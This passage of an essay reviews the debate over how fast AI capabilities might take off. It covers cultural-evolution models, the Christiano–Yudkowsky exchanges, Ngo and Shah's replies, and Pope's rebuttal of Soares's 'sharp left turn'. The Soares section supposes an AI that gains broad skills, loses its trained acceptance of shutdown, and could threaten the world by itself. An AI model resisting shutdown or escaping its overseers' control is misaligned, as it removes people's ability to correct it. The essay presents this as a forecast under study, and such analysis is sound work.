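In the model, a population of 4,000 can keep improving its simpler skills while it loses the harder ones. Technology declines even though brains stay the same, because there are too few people to learn from.

The Tasmanian evidence may have another explanation. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the islanders' technology suited their circumstances, and that they may have given up fishing because other food gave them more for the same effort. Read also found that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits varied more closely with their environment than with their population size. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, by contrast, found that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies.

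The model also assumes that every learner can identify and reach the best performer, which is more plausible in a village than on an island of 68,000 square kilometres. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* shows that population size matters much less if a technique's complexity is defined as the dependence between its parts.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable to Henrich. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, groups accumulate improvements more readily when they are larger or only partly connected, and when members can teach or talk. Participants have improved paper aeroplanes and baskets over successive "generations", sometimes without understanding why a change worked. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which specialisation gives a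 population more skills but can make it more vulnerable to a fall in numbers, which makes sense if only a few people hold each skill.

In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps among dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that hominids had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. Early populations were probably small, so this finding fits the top row of the table, where fewer than a hundred people can keep an easy skill alive. The lack of long gaps could also be explained by tools so simple that hominids could reinvent them whenever they forgot how to make them.

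### The cultural explanation enters the AI debate

Henrich brought much of this research together in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), and people who doubted a sudden AI takeoff soon began to cite it. Part of the book is about how badly intelligent people do without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after weeks of eating nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to make safe. The explorers did not prepare it fully, and they starved even though their stomachs were nearly full. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

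Henrich explains human origins as a feedback loop. When there is useful knowledge to learn, natural selection favours brains that can learn it, and such brains accumulate more knowledge. He argues that most species never enter the loop because of a start-up problem. A large brain uses too much energy to be worth having unless there is plenty worth learning, but a large stock of knowledge can't build up without large brains. Henrich speculates that living on the ground may have helped our ancestors overcome this problem by freeing their hands and pushing them into larger groups for protection, where they could watch one another.

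In the debate about AI, the start-up problem is a reason to think that entering the loop was a one-time gain. A system slightly better than people at learning would join an economy that already accumulates knowledge, and might be an exceptionally productive worker without creating its own civilisation.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his November 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence works only in combination with a body and an environment. He asked whether a human brain placed in an octopus would survive for more than a few days. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He argued that because civilisation as a whole builds AI, making one mind more intelligent would not by itself start an intelligence explosion. He added that science already improves its own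 tools and has attracted exponentially more people and money, yet in his judgement its progress has been roughly linear.

Yudkowsky replied in December. He accepted that people need an environment to learn from, but not that it explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argued that human brains, shaped on the savannah, were general enough to put people on the Moon. He also repeated his 2008 argument that science's past growth is a poor guide because researchers' brains had stayed the same.

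Experience with home-reared apes supports Yudkowsky's first point, because living in a human culture was not enough to give them human abilities. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their child. After years of training she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's vocal tract and limited control of its voice make speech especially hard, so her case exaggerates the mental difference between chimpanzees and humans, but chimpanzees taught to use signs have not acquired human language or science either.

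A few weeks before Chollet's essay, Yudkowsky had used the Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example of a machine that did without human culture. It started with only the rules and none of the knowledge that people had built up over centuries. After three days of playing itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. But it played 4.9 million games in those three days, so it had accumulated a lot of experience of its own. Go also has exact rules, and the result is certain as soon as a game ends. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can quickly replace a human tradition where it can test ideas very easily, which is rarely possible in medicine or engineering.

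In 2020 Vinding used the cultural argument to challenge the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as people today, so the gap in scientific knowledge opened long after the split from chimpanzees and mostly through cultural change. He called this history a story of recursive self-improvement, in which ideas and tools improved one another between brains rather than inside them. He concluded that anyone who attributes the whole gap to individual brains will expect too much from an improvement inside one machine.

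Vinding's account of timing is right about what people have achieved, but achievement is not the same as potential. A baby from 100,000 years ago, raised today, could probably learn physics, but a baby chimpanzee could not. That difference evolved before anyone knew any physics. Vinding partly recognises this when he calls the human brain uniquely suited to culture.

He also questions the idea that all human ability falls within a narrow band that AI is likely to pass through in an instant. On the Elo scale, which is used to predict results between chess players, a beginner has about 300 points and the best human rating ever is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. Computers needed four decades and about a million times more computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. The human range in chess is therefore wide, and the best player is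 much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Chess skill has a limit, though, because no one can do better than choose the best move every time. Designing engines or drugs has no such obvious ceiling, so chess is better evidence of how wide the human range is than of how much room lies above it.

### Why the credit cannot simply be divided

Viki, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, learned to say only a few words. The explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, where they lacked the local culture's knowledge of how to survive. If brains and culture are both necessary, it may be impossible to say what share of human success is due to each.

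Suppose a species' power equals its individual ability multiplied by its accumulated knowledge. If chimpanzees have 1 unit of each, and humans have 4 units of ability and 1,000 of knowledge, then human power is 4,000, which is 3,999 more than that of chimpanzees. The share of this increase credited to brains depends on which factor we change first. Brains account for 3 units if we raise ability first, and 3,000 if we raise knowledge first.

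| Order of change | Increase credited to brains | Increase credited to culture |
|---|---|---|
| Brains, then culture | 3 | 3,996 |
| Culture, then brains | 3,000 | 999 |

The two cases have the same start and finish, but brains get less than 0.1 per cent of the credit in one and 75 per cent in the other. Someone could measure everything in hominid history and still defend either figure.

For forecasting, a better question is what greater individual ability would do at the present level of culture. In the example, doubling ability from 4 to 8 units now adds 4,000, as much as all human power so far. When knowledge stood at 1 unit, the same doubling would have added only 4. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of the accumulated knowledge, so a genius of 100,000 years ago is a poor comparison. The cultural explanation of human success therefore doesn't by itself make a powerful single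 system unlikely.

This conclusion depends on multiplying ability by culture, but culture can also substitute for ability. A pocket calculator lets an ordinary person do sums that once required unusual talent, which makes the talent less valuable. As culture grows, extra intelligence adds less if most accumulated knowledge works like the calculator, but more if most of it works like a library, which is more useful to a better reader. Both kinds of knowledge exist, and none of the experiments with apes, bees or children measures the balance between them in a modern economy.

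People also already have access to human culture, so an AI gets ahead only by using that culture better or adding to it faster. Henrich's model shows how individual ability could affect how fast culture accumulates. If better learners reduce α/β from 9 to 7, the population needed to keep a skill falls from 4,550 to 616. A fairly small improvement in learning can therefore start accumulation in a population that was previously too small for it, which is another reason not to treat brains and culture as rival explanations.

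Software can copy a stored skill exactly, which corresponds to an α of zero. The critical population then falls below one, so even a single system could accumulate improvements. Adding more copies helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand copies to a million raises the improvement per generation only from 7.5β to 14.4β. The model also assumes that everyone immediately knows which of the N attempts was best. For a new drug or chip, finding that out can take longer than producing all the attempts.

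## Whether evolution was selecting for technology at all, 2018 to 2021

By 2018 Paul Christiano thought that the gap between chimpanzees and humans was the best argument for a fast takeoff, though he found it weak. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. If evolution had been improving technological ability all along, the comparison would suggest that tripling the size of a nearly useless AI system and adjusting it slightly could produce one that transforms the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano replied that evolution had been improving other abilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo later named this the changing selection pressures argument.

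### The argument and its premises

Christiano's general case for a slow takeoff comes from ordinary technology. People can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention before they can build the good one, and a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still change the world. He counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern. Chimpanzees look like another, because their brains resemble ours closely and they have had hardly any comparable effect. Christiano's explanation has four premises:

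1. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection has done little to improve these abilities.

2. What natural selection favours can change quickly when a species or its surroundings change.

3. An ability that selection has neglected can then improve very fast, because simple changes that would improve it are still available.

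4. AI developers will select for usefulness throughout, so they will make such simple changes early.

If all four are true, AI should become useful gradually, and no system should be both nearly useless and one small change away from transforming the world.

Christiano gave two reasons why natural selection would neglect something as valuable as culture. Selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a skill today for its value to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and someone who passes on knowledge gains little, even if the group gains a great deal.

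In an interview, Christiano suggested that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might outcompete humans at those tasks. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore have very different abilities from a chimpanzee, because its designers would already have applied its intelligence to useful work.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the company sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The products were good all along, but outsiders might think the company had suddenly become far more capable. This could happen only under a boss who was uninterested in profit, and AI companies don't have such bosses.

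### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how technological ability can jump without a jump in the quality of the brain. Technological ability is w times R, where R is the quality of the designs that evolution can reach at a given time and w is the share of that quality that goes into technology. The share depends on how much technology matters for survival. Suppose R grows by about 2 per cent per period, and w rises from 0.05 to 0.5 when a new way of life makes tools and teaching important.

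| Period | R | w under natural selection | Ability under natural selection | Ability if w were always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 102 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 51 |
| 3 | 104 | 0.5 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 106 | 0.5 | 53 | 53 |

Between periods 2 and 3, ability under natural selection rises tenfold, while R grows by 2 per cent. A developer who cared about technology from the start would see the steady growth in the last column.

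The model assumes that R grows smoothly, which Christiano's opponents dispute. If w had instead been 0.5 throughout, and R had been 10, 10.2, 104 and then 106, ability would have followed the same path. Fossils and tools are at best evidence of the product of w and R, so they can't show which of the two jumped. Yudkowsky's attempt to estimate the returns to intelligence from hominid brain size had the same problem.

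Christiano didn't claim to know that w had changed, but he argued that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Let p be the probability that, if minds improve gradually, a shift in selection would still produce an abrupt rise like ours. If minds improve in jumps, the probability of an abrupt rise is at most 1, so observing the rise can multiply the odds in favour of jumps by no more than 1/p.

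Someone who starts with a 20 per cent belief in jumps has odds of 1 to 4. If p is 0.5, the odds can rise to at most 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If p is 0.05, they can rise to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. Christiano's argument is therefore strong only if his explanation was fairly likely to begin with. Yudkowsky thought it wasn't, and said that theories that explain away the few awkward pieces of data often have low prior probabilities.

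### How close chimpanzees were to culture

In his 2020 post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo complained that an influential argument had received very little scrutiny. He asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He gave the first claim a 50 per cent chance and the second 30 per cent, and warned that both were hard to make precise.

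A commenter noticed that these figures counted against Christiano's argument. If it needs both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15 per cent chance of being right. Yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that each step further into a sub-argument leaves out more relevant considerations, so even a clear result there should have a limited effect on the overall forecast.

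Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved. Ngo answered that by "simple" he meant changes that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in about 100,000 years, or some 4,000 chimpanzee generations. That is less than 2 per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

He thought chimpanzees had fairly good general thinking and social skills but lacked cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations for this and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

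| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Supports Christiano |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | AI could gain new skills rapidly once it has the prerequisites |

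A steady improvement in copying can make culture abruptly more valuable, even if selection has favoured culture all along. If each learner copies a skill correctly from the previous one with probability p, an average of 1/(1 − p) people hold the skill before it is lost. Raising p from 50 to 55 per cent increases that average from 2 people to 2.2, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent increases it from 10 to 20.

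A reader replied that skills differ in difficulty. Animals might learn to pass on fishing long before they could pass on house-building, so the number of skills a population kept could still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that his example was not conclusive, but thought accurate copying matters more when skills build on one another. Since software can be copied exactly, a similar threshold for AI would have to involve something else, such as recognising which ideas are worth learning.

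The explanation that favours Christiano has difficulties too. A single chimpanzee that could talk might gain nothing, because language needs listeners, and listeners need some protection from lies. But Ngo pointed out that many animals have evolved altruism despite similar obstacles, often by helping relatives first. If early forms of culture would have been so useful to chimpanzees, it is puzzling that they didn't spread in the same way. He still gave this explanation the highest estimate, because he could imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

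### What developers might overlook

Christiano's conclusion fails if AI developers are likely to miss something simple, as evolution may have done for millions of years. Ngo gave the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the book *Perceptrons* in 1969. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could greatly increase chimpanzees' fitness. Developers have humans to imitate, but Ngo thought this had taught them little about how intelligence works.

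Ngo distinguished between ideas that substitute for computing power and ideas that complement it. If an idea that complements computing power is overlooked, it matters more when it is found, provided computing power has kept growing in the meantime. Suppose a substitute, such as hand-written knowledge of a game, adds 10 units to a system's performance. It doubles the performance of a system that already scores 10, but improves one that scores 1,000 by only 1 per cent. Suppose instead that a complement raises performance from C^0.3 to C^0.5, where C is computing power. Finding it when C is 100 multiplies performance by 2.5, while finding it when C is a million multiplies performance by 16.

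Ngo guessed that ideas had mostly been substitutes when AI systems relied on specialised knowledge, and were becoming complements as researchers turned to general methods that use large amounts of computing. If so, a late discovery could cause a bigger jump than an early one. He was very uncertain about this. The numbers here are only illustrations.

He also doubted that developers can select for usefulness directly. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to score well on a measurable task, which may differ from what the developers want. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained to predict text, and its other skills appeared as by-products. If developers build a very capable AI by training on whatever is easy to measure and hoping that the skills carry over, they could fail to select for an ability, as happened in evolution. That ability would remain weak until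 someone found a way to train it, and then improve quickly.

Christiano had partly anticipated this. He accepted that neglected abilities often improve suddenly while a single network is training, but denied that this happens to the machine learning field as a whole. With many teams looking for profitable improvements, somebody should notice what the others miss. Ngo replied that problems now confined to individual systems could spread as AI becomes more general. But he also offered a reason for gradual progress that doesn't depend on developers being clever: an AI with uneven abilities can still be valuable because people can fill in the gaps, whereas an animal in the wild has to manage everything itself.

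### Shah's reply about the target of selection

Ngo had asked whether developers would be cleverer than evolution at finding simple improvements. Shah thought the important difference was what developers and evolution each select for. He would expect gradual progress even if developers searched as blindly as evolution does, as long as they kept the more useful systems and discarded the less useful ones.

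He illustrated the point with his own education. If he studied physics for years and then needed abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity, he would learn it much faster than a beginner, and a graph of his algebra ability would show a sudden jump. It would be strange to call this an oversight in how he had learned algebra, because he had been trying to learn physics. If he had studied algebra from the start, the jump would not have appeared.

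Ngo answered that, because culture eventually increased fitness enormously, one can legitimately say either that evolution wasn't selecting for culture or that it was selecting for fitness badly. Shah accepted that the second description isn't false but thought it useless for prediction. He wanted to drop words such as "trying" and "dumb" and ask only which traits selection favors.

Shah also questioned whether poor optimisation makes jumps more likely. He argued that better understanding lets people find more fundamental ideas, and gave nuclear weapons as a case where such an idea produced a jump. Ngo replied that people are clever enough to make big breakthroughs but often spend a long time looking in the wrong place, while unused computing power accumulates.

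Ngo and Shah came closest to a clear disagreement over a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo asked whether the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than that of the hominid lineage. He leaned slightly towards no, because minds may become much more useful once certain combinations of skills come together. Shah expected smoother progress, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

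The thought experiment shows that Shah's reply applies only to jumps caused by a change of target. Selecting for the right target removes those jumps, but if the usefulness of minds itself rises in steep steps, even a breeder with the right goal will encounter them.

### Average people and von Neumann

A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay proposed a version of the argument for fast takeoff that Christiano's reply didn't seem to cover. An average person has a brain about the same size as John von Neumann's but is far worse at making technology. Both are human, so evolution can't have been selecting for different things in their ancestors. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion, includes notes from a reading group that used Einstein for the comparison and considered it stronger than the one with chimpanzees.

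Christiano answered that his argument applies here too, though less strongly, because humans have been under more selection for technological ability than chimpanzees have. He thought the relevance to AI depends on why people's abilities vary. If the cause is harmful mutations, we can learn little about AI from the variation, because defects can leave a person anywhere between peak ability and a coma. If people differ because their brains make different trade-offs between abilities, we may learn something about human psychology by comparing them, but this helps with AI only if the trade-off involves something like computing power. He rejected brain size as the main cause because the differences in ability are too large and too much else varies.

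Christiano also looked at skills that are easier to measure. Machines had crossed the human range slowly in chess, but faster in recognising images and speech, abilities that evolution had selected for much more strongly. He allowed that language might be an exception, since it evolved recently but machines seemed likely to cross the human range in it quickly.

Christiano's attempt to put a number on the gap went less well. In one half-marathon, he found that runners' times had a standard deviation of more than 10 per cent, so someone as exceptional as von Neumann would run about 50 per cent faster than average. He then looked up how long the land speed record had taken to rise by each 50 per cent or so. It rose from 40 miles per hour in 1898 to 450 in 1964, in six such steps averaging 11 years each. Christiano had expected longer gaps and admitted that the figures seemed to undermine his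 point. When he tried to convert them into a forecast for computers, which improve about ten times faster than cars, he got less than a year and called the exercise a parody of itself.

His last answer used the same reasoning as the 1/p limit. He guessed that for about half of all skills, human ability covers a large part of the possible range. Finding that it does so for science can therefore at most double the odds of a theory that predicts it. That seems a fair estimate of the comparison's value. The difference between von Neumann and an average person shows that brains of similar size can differ enormously in what they achieve, but not how long engineers would need to get from one level to the other.

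### Yudkowsky's replies of 2018 and 2021

Yudkowsky first responded to the argument briefly, in comments reprinted in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*. He wrote that hominids had become good at science very quickly, and that he could not see why it was an answer to say that evolution had not selected for scientific ability. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that the word "discontinuity" misrepresented their view. Soares expected different teams to build systems with different learning curves, some of them "very, very steep early on". A new system might then surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon without any break in its learning curve.

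Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she was already using "discontinuity" for cases in which one system does much better than the previous one. By that definition, Soares's scenario would count as a discontinuity. But another participant noted that even a continuous path from system to system could be steep enough to give one project a decisive lead. A project two months ahead of another would be 12 per cent more capable if ability doubled every year, but about 400 times as capable if it doubled every week.

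In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay point by point, then debated him in a chat, and they published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). As in his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky stressed how general human brains are. They evolved for tasks such as chipping hand-axes, yet they can master everything needed to build a nuclear plant. He thought chimpanzees were nearly useless because they lack this generality. Since natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he concluded that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must make many fields accessible at once.

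He conceded that developers who select for generality should get a different curve from evolution's. Systems such as GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero were already general in a shallow way that no animal had been. But he called it an argument from ignorance to conclude that a different curve would be a smooth one. In his view, Christiano gave reasons why the comparison with evolution might not apply, then went back to assuming smoothness without ever having defended it.

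The criticism is partly fair. Christiano's premises do not imply that minds improve smoothly, and he relied on the history of other technologies to support that claim. But the small change that Yudkowsky inferred from the hominid record is consistent with Christiano's argument, because his third premise requires simple changes with large effects. They disagreed about when developers will make such changes. Christiano expected them early, while systems are still too weak for the improvement to transform anything. Yudkowsky found it plausible that generality would first appear in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain, but he denied that this would leave years to spare, because developers could soon run the same system with a hundred times the computing power.

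Someone at MIRI had drawn a similar conclusion from Christiano's first premise in an earlier discussion. If evolution selected only weakly for general intelligence, animals are a poor guide to how much machinery it needs, and dangerous AI might arrive before anything looks "human-level". It remained unclear whether developers would reach dangerous AI through a few large discoveries or many small ones.

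### Gradual causes with abrupt effects

Yudkowsky also attacked the idea that a system with most of the technology should have much of the effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano claimed that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month or an hour.

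To explain how this could happen, he returned to his comparison with nuclear reactors, this time with k just below and just above 1. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a reactor with k at 0.999 has about 370 after 1,000 generations, and one with k at 1.001 has about 2,700. After 10,000 generations, the first almost certainly has none left and the second has 22 million.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions whether the comparison fits AI, because AI has no obvious counterpart to the loss of neutrons. Any system that keeps finding improvements to itself is above the threshold, and the speed of takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes. But the post gives another example of gradual causes with abrupt effects. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year and nobody can measure it well. A minor journal reports some progress on a test in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society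 changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Christiano answered in the chat that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, then some years earlier there should have been a system that could do so in a month, and that system would have taken off first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it improved as fast as their work did. He said that expecting anything else was like predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, when the obvious prediction was that it would overtake genetic evolution once it was equally fast.

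Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and doubted that anyone could measure this for hominids or for AI. The archaeological record gives at most a rough answer. While brains more than doubled in size, the number of steps needed to make a stone tool rose little, and tools became much more complicated only later. That looks more like a slow crossover than a sudden one, but steps per tool and brain volume cannot be compared on a common scale.

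Christiano accepted that his reply depends on people building and using the slower system when it becomes possible. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused, for unrelated reasons, to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds. In the illustration, w would be low and then suddenly rise. He also attributed AlphaGo's sharp progress to a change in effort, since a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expected fewer such surprises once companies were spending trillions of dollars on AI. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep much of the intermediate technology out of use, so output might grow normally until a dangerous prototype appeared.

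Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky's scenario looks much like Christiano's until shortly before the end. Months later they settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Which premises evidence could test

A late-2021 survey of evolutionary analogies identified several factual questions that participants in the debate had mostly skipped. When did selection for intelligence become strong, and what is the evidence? How much of the rise in human abilities came from individual intelligence rather than other causes? What corresponds in AI to a change in selection pressure?

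The timing of early toolmaking is a problem for a simple version of Christiano's argument. Hominids made stone tools for more than two million years before cumulative culture appears in the archaeological record. If sharp flakes helped them get food, selection would probably have favoured toolmaking throughout that time. Christiano can answer that making a flake is different from accumulating culture, and that selection for accumulation may have begun much later. Evidence of teaching, or of groups exchanging techniques, would help date that change, but neither practice leaves clear traces in stone.

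Comparing living species can't settle the question either. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a later commentary, warns against assuming that whatever is unusual about modern humans caused their rise. Human children absorb far more knowledge from others than young chimpanzees do, but humans may have evolved that capacity after culture had begun to accumulate. The commentary notes that chihuahuas also differ greatly from wolves, yet nobody would explain this by a hidden surplus of loyalty and harmlessness in the chihuahua's ancestors.

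Researchers can test the premise about developers more directly, by checking whether AI abilities improve suddenly when training begins to reward them and whether other teams had already marketed weaker versions. Usefulness is also a less constant target than Christiano's argument suggests, because what customers will pay for depends on what AI can already do.

The debate leaves the gap between chimpanzees and humans as weak evidence for a jump in AI. Christiano explained plausibly how human abilities could have risen abruptly while the quality of minds improved gradually, and nobody in the debate showed that he was wrong. But his explanation gives no reason to think that the quality of minds does improve gradually, and he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

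## Whether AI training corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime of learning, 2022 to 2025

Christiano and his critics argued about what evolution had selected for, and mostly assumed that AI developers play the role of evolution. From 2022 the debate turned to AI training itself, which changes a neural network through a long series of small adjustments to its parameters. Training resembles evolution in that a process with no understanding of the system gradually improves it, but it also resembles the learning a brain does between birth and adulthood. The choice of analogy matters for takeoff speed because evolution, unlike an individual's learning, eventually produced something far faster than itself.

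### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI whose skills extended far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would master these fields well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. Soares called this change a "sharp left turn". He thought the AI probably wouldn't need training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first going through generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

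He expected the AI's alignment to fail at the same moment. Natural selection made our ancestors reproduce by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and invented condoms. Soares feared that an AI trained to accept shutdown would likewise keep its abilities but lose its obedience once it could think about situations far from its training.

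The argument that a sharp left turn would be fast usually involves two levels of learning. Evolution, a slow outer process, built brains, which learn far faster than genes change. Training is also an outer process, so it might build something inside an AI that gains abilities faster than training can add them. Soares wrote little about this mechanism. He argued that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that developers push far enough will become generally capable, as our ancestors did. He distinguished this from recursive self-improvement. People have far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

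Some people objected that somebody would build a slightly weaker system first. Soares pointed to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, in which humans with machines sharply outperform every other species. Those gains were sharp, but they came very late. People first flew in 1783, in a balloon, about 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Their brains were no larger than their ancestors' had been, so something other than brain size must explain the timing. Soares mentioned the reply that culture was responsible, and that nothing already inside human culture could gain the same advantage over it, but he chose not to argue the point.

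### Pope's rebuttal

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made the cultural reply in detail. He accepted that human abilities rose abruptly, but blamed a peculiarity of evolution that AI training doesn't share. His argument has five steps:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them. Only their genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those very slightly.

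2. Culture let humans pass on a fraction of what they had learned, so each generation had better material to learn from than the last.

3. Within-lifetime learning is so much faster than genetic change that even a small fraction was enough to transform the rate of progress. Brains did not need to improve suddenly, and Pope thought they had improved smoothly.

4. AI training already writes what a system learns into parameters that developers can keep. No huge quantity of discarded learning is waiting for someone to find a way to save it.

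5. The cause of the human jump is therefore absent from AI development, and the jump is no reason to expect another.

Pope concluded that forecasters of AI progress shouldn't refer to evolution, even as an illustration. He compared evolution to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may worry about fires, but they can't learn anything about that risk from this company.

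### The arithmetic behind the billion

Pope assumed that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds. Evolution makes one update to the species' genes in that time. He then assumed that only one in 10,000 of the brain's updates becomes a lasting part of culture.

Updates in a generation = 2 × 631 million = 1.26 billion

Updates that last = 1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 = 126,000

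He rounded the second figure and wrote that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. That figure measures how much faster change became once people kept a little of what each generation learned. The billion instead measures how much learning each generation did for every step of evolution, and nearly all of that learning used to be lost.

The calculation also requires an assumption about how much a brain update is worth relative to an evolutionary one. Pope treated them as equal, and added that a brain update is probably worth more because brains learn better than evolution does. But one generation of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population, while one brain update might record where a piece of fruit fell. The next table shows how the result depends on these assumptions.

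| Assumptions | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|
| Pope's figures | 126,000 |
| A brain makes ten updates a second | 631,000 |
| People keep one update in a million | 1,260 |
| A generation of selection is worth 1,000 brain updates | 126 |
| People keep one update in a million, and a generation of selection is worth 1,000 | 1.3 |
| A generation of selection is worth a million brain updates | 0.13 |

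Using 30-year generations or counting only waking hours changes the answer by less than a factor of two. The share that people keep and the exchange rate matter far more, and Pope had no measurement of either.

Stone tools provide a rough check. If culture had changed 126,000 times faster than genes since it became visible in the archaeological record 600,000 years ago, those 30,000 generations would have brought as much change as 3.8 billion generations of genetic evolution. In fact, the number of steps needed to make the most complicated stone tools rose only from 7 to 18. For most of that period, people must have kept much less than one update in 10,000, or else the updates were worth very little. This is compatible with Pope's explanation, which requires only that culture eventually became much faster than genes. But in that case, how abruptly human abilities rose depends on how quickly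 people got better at keeping what they learned, which his arithmetic doesn't cover.

### What AI training throws away

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which seems to discard everything the last one learned. Pope answered that each leading model uses so much more computing than its predecessor that reusing earlier training would save little. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or 11 per cent, of what the newest one used, and if each uses only three times as much, they used 50 per cent. Reusing all of it would help, but by far less than a billionfold.

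AI developers also divide optimisation between inner and outer learning processes differently from evolution. Pope argued that to reproduce the human case, developers would have to put a separate learning process inside their system, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. They have no reason to do this, because using the computing for one large training run works better. He cited a method whose inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computing.

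Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, complicate this comparison. A chain might run to 100,000 steps. Training then adjusts the parameters once and discards the chain, which looks a little like an animal's life followed by one step of evolution. However, training can adjust the parameters in response to what the chain contains, whereas evolution can't copy an animal's memories into its offspring's genes. Each new chain also starts from a model that has kept the results of all its earlier training, and 100,000 steps is far fewer than a billion.

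Pope described two feedback loops that could still cause a fast takeoff. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up at about the time they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expected both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, since neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thought the gains would be narrower. In his view, people became versatile because science kept widening the range of things they could learn from, so an AI would need fresh data for each new field.

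AI progress could become very fast even with a smaller speedup than the one culture brought, because AI research is already much faster than genetic evolution was. Speeding up evolution 100,000 times would fit 2 million years of change into 20 years, while speeding up AI research only tenfold would fit a decade of progress into one year.

### Whether the human case still counts as evidence

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "no" in Pope's title. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) imagined a history in which civilisation took millions of years of steady gains to reach its present level, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who learned of such a history would surely become less worried about a sharp left turn, so the actual history must raise the probability of one.

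Pope answered in the comments under Mowshowitz's *Response* that such a history is close to impossible and would contradict his models of how learning systems gain abilities. He claimed that humans would almost certainly have made a sharp left turn whether or not learning systems in general tend to make one. If so, the human case can't be used to tell whether that general tendency exists.

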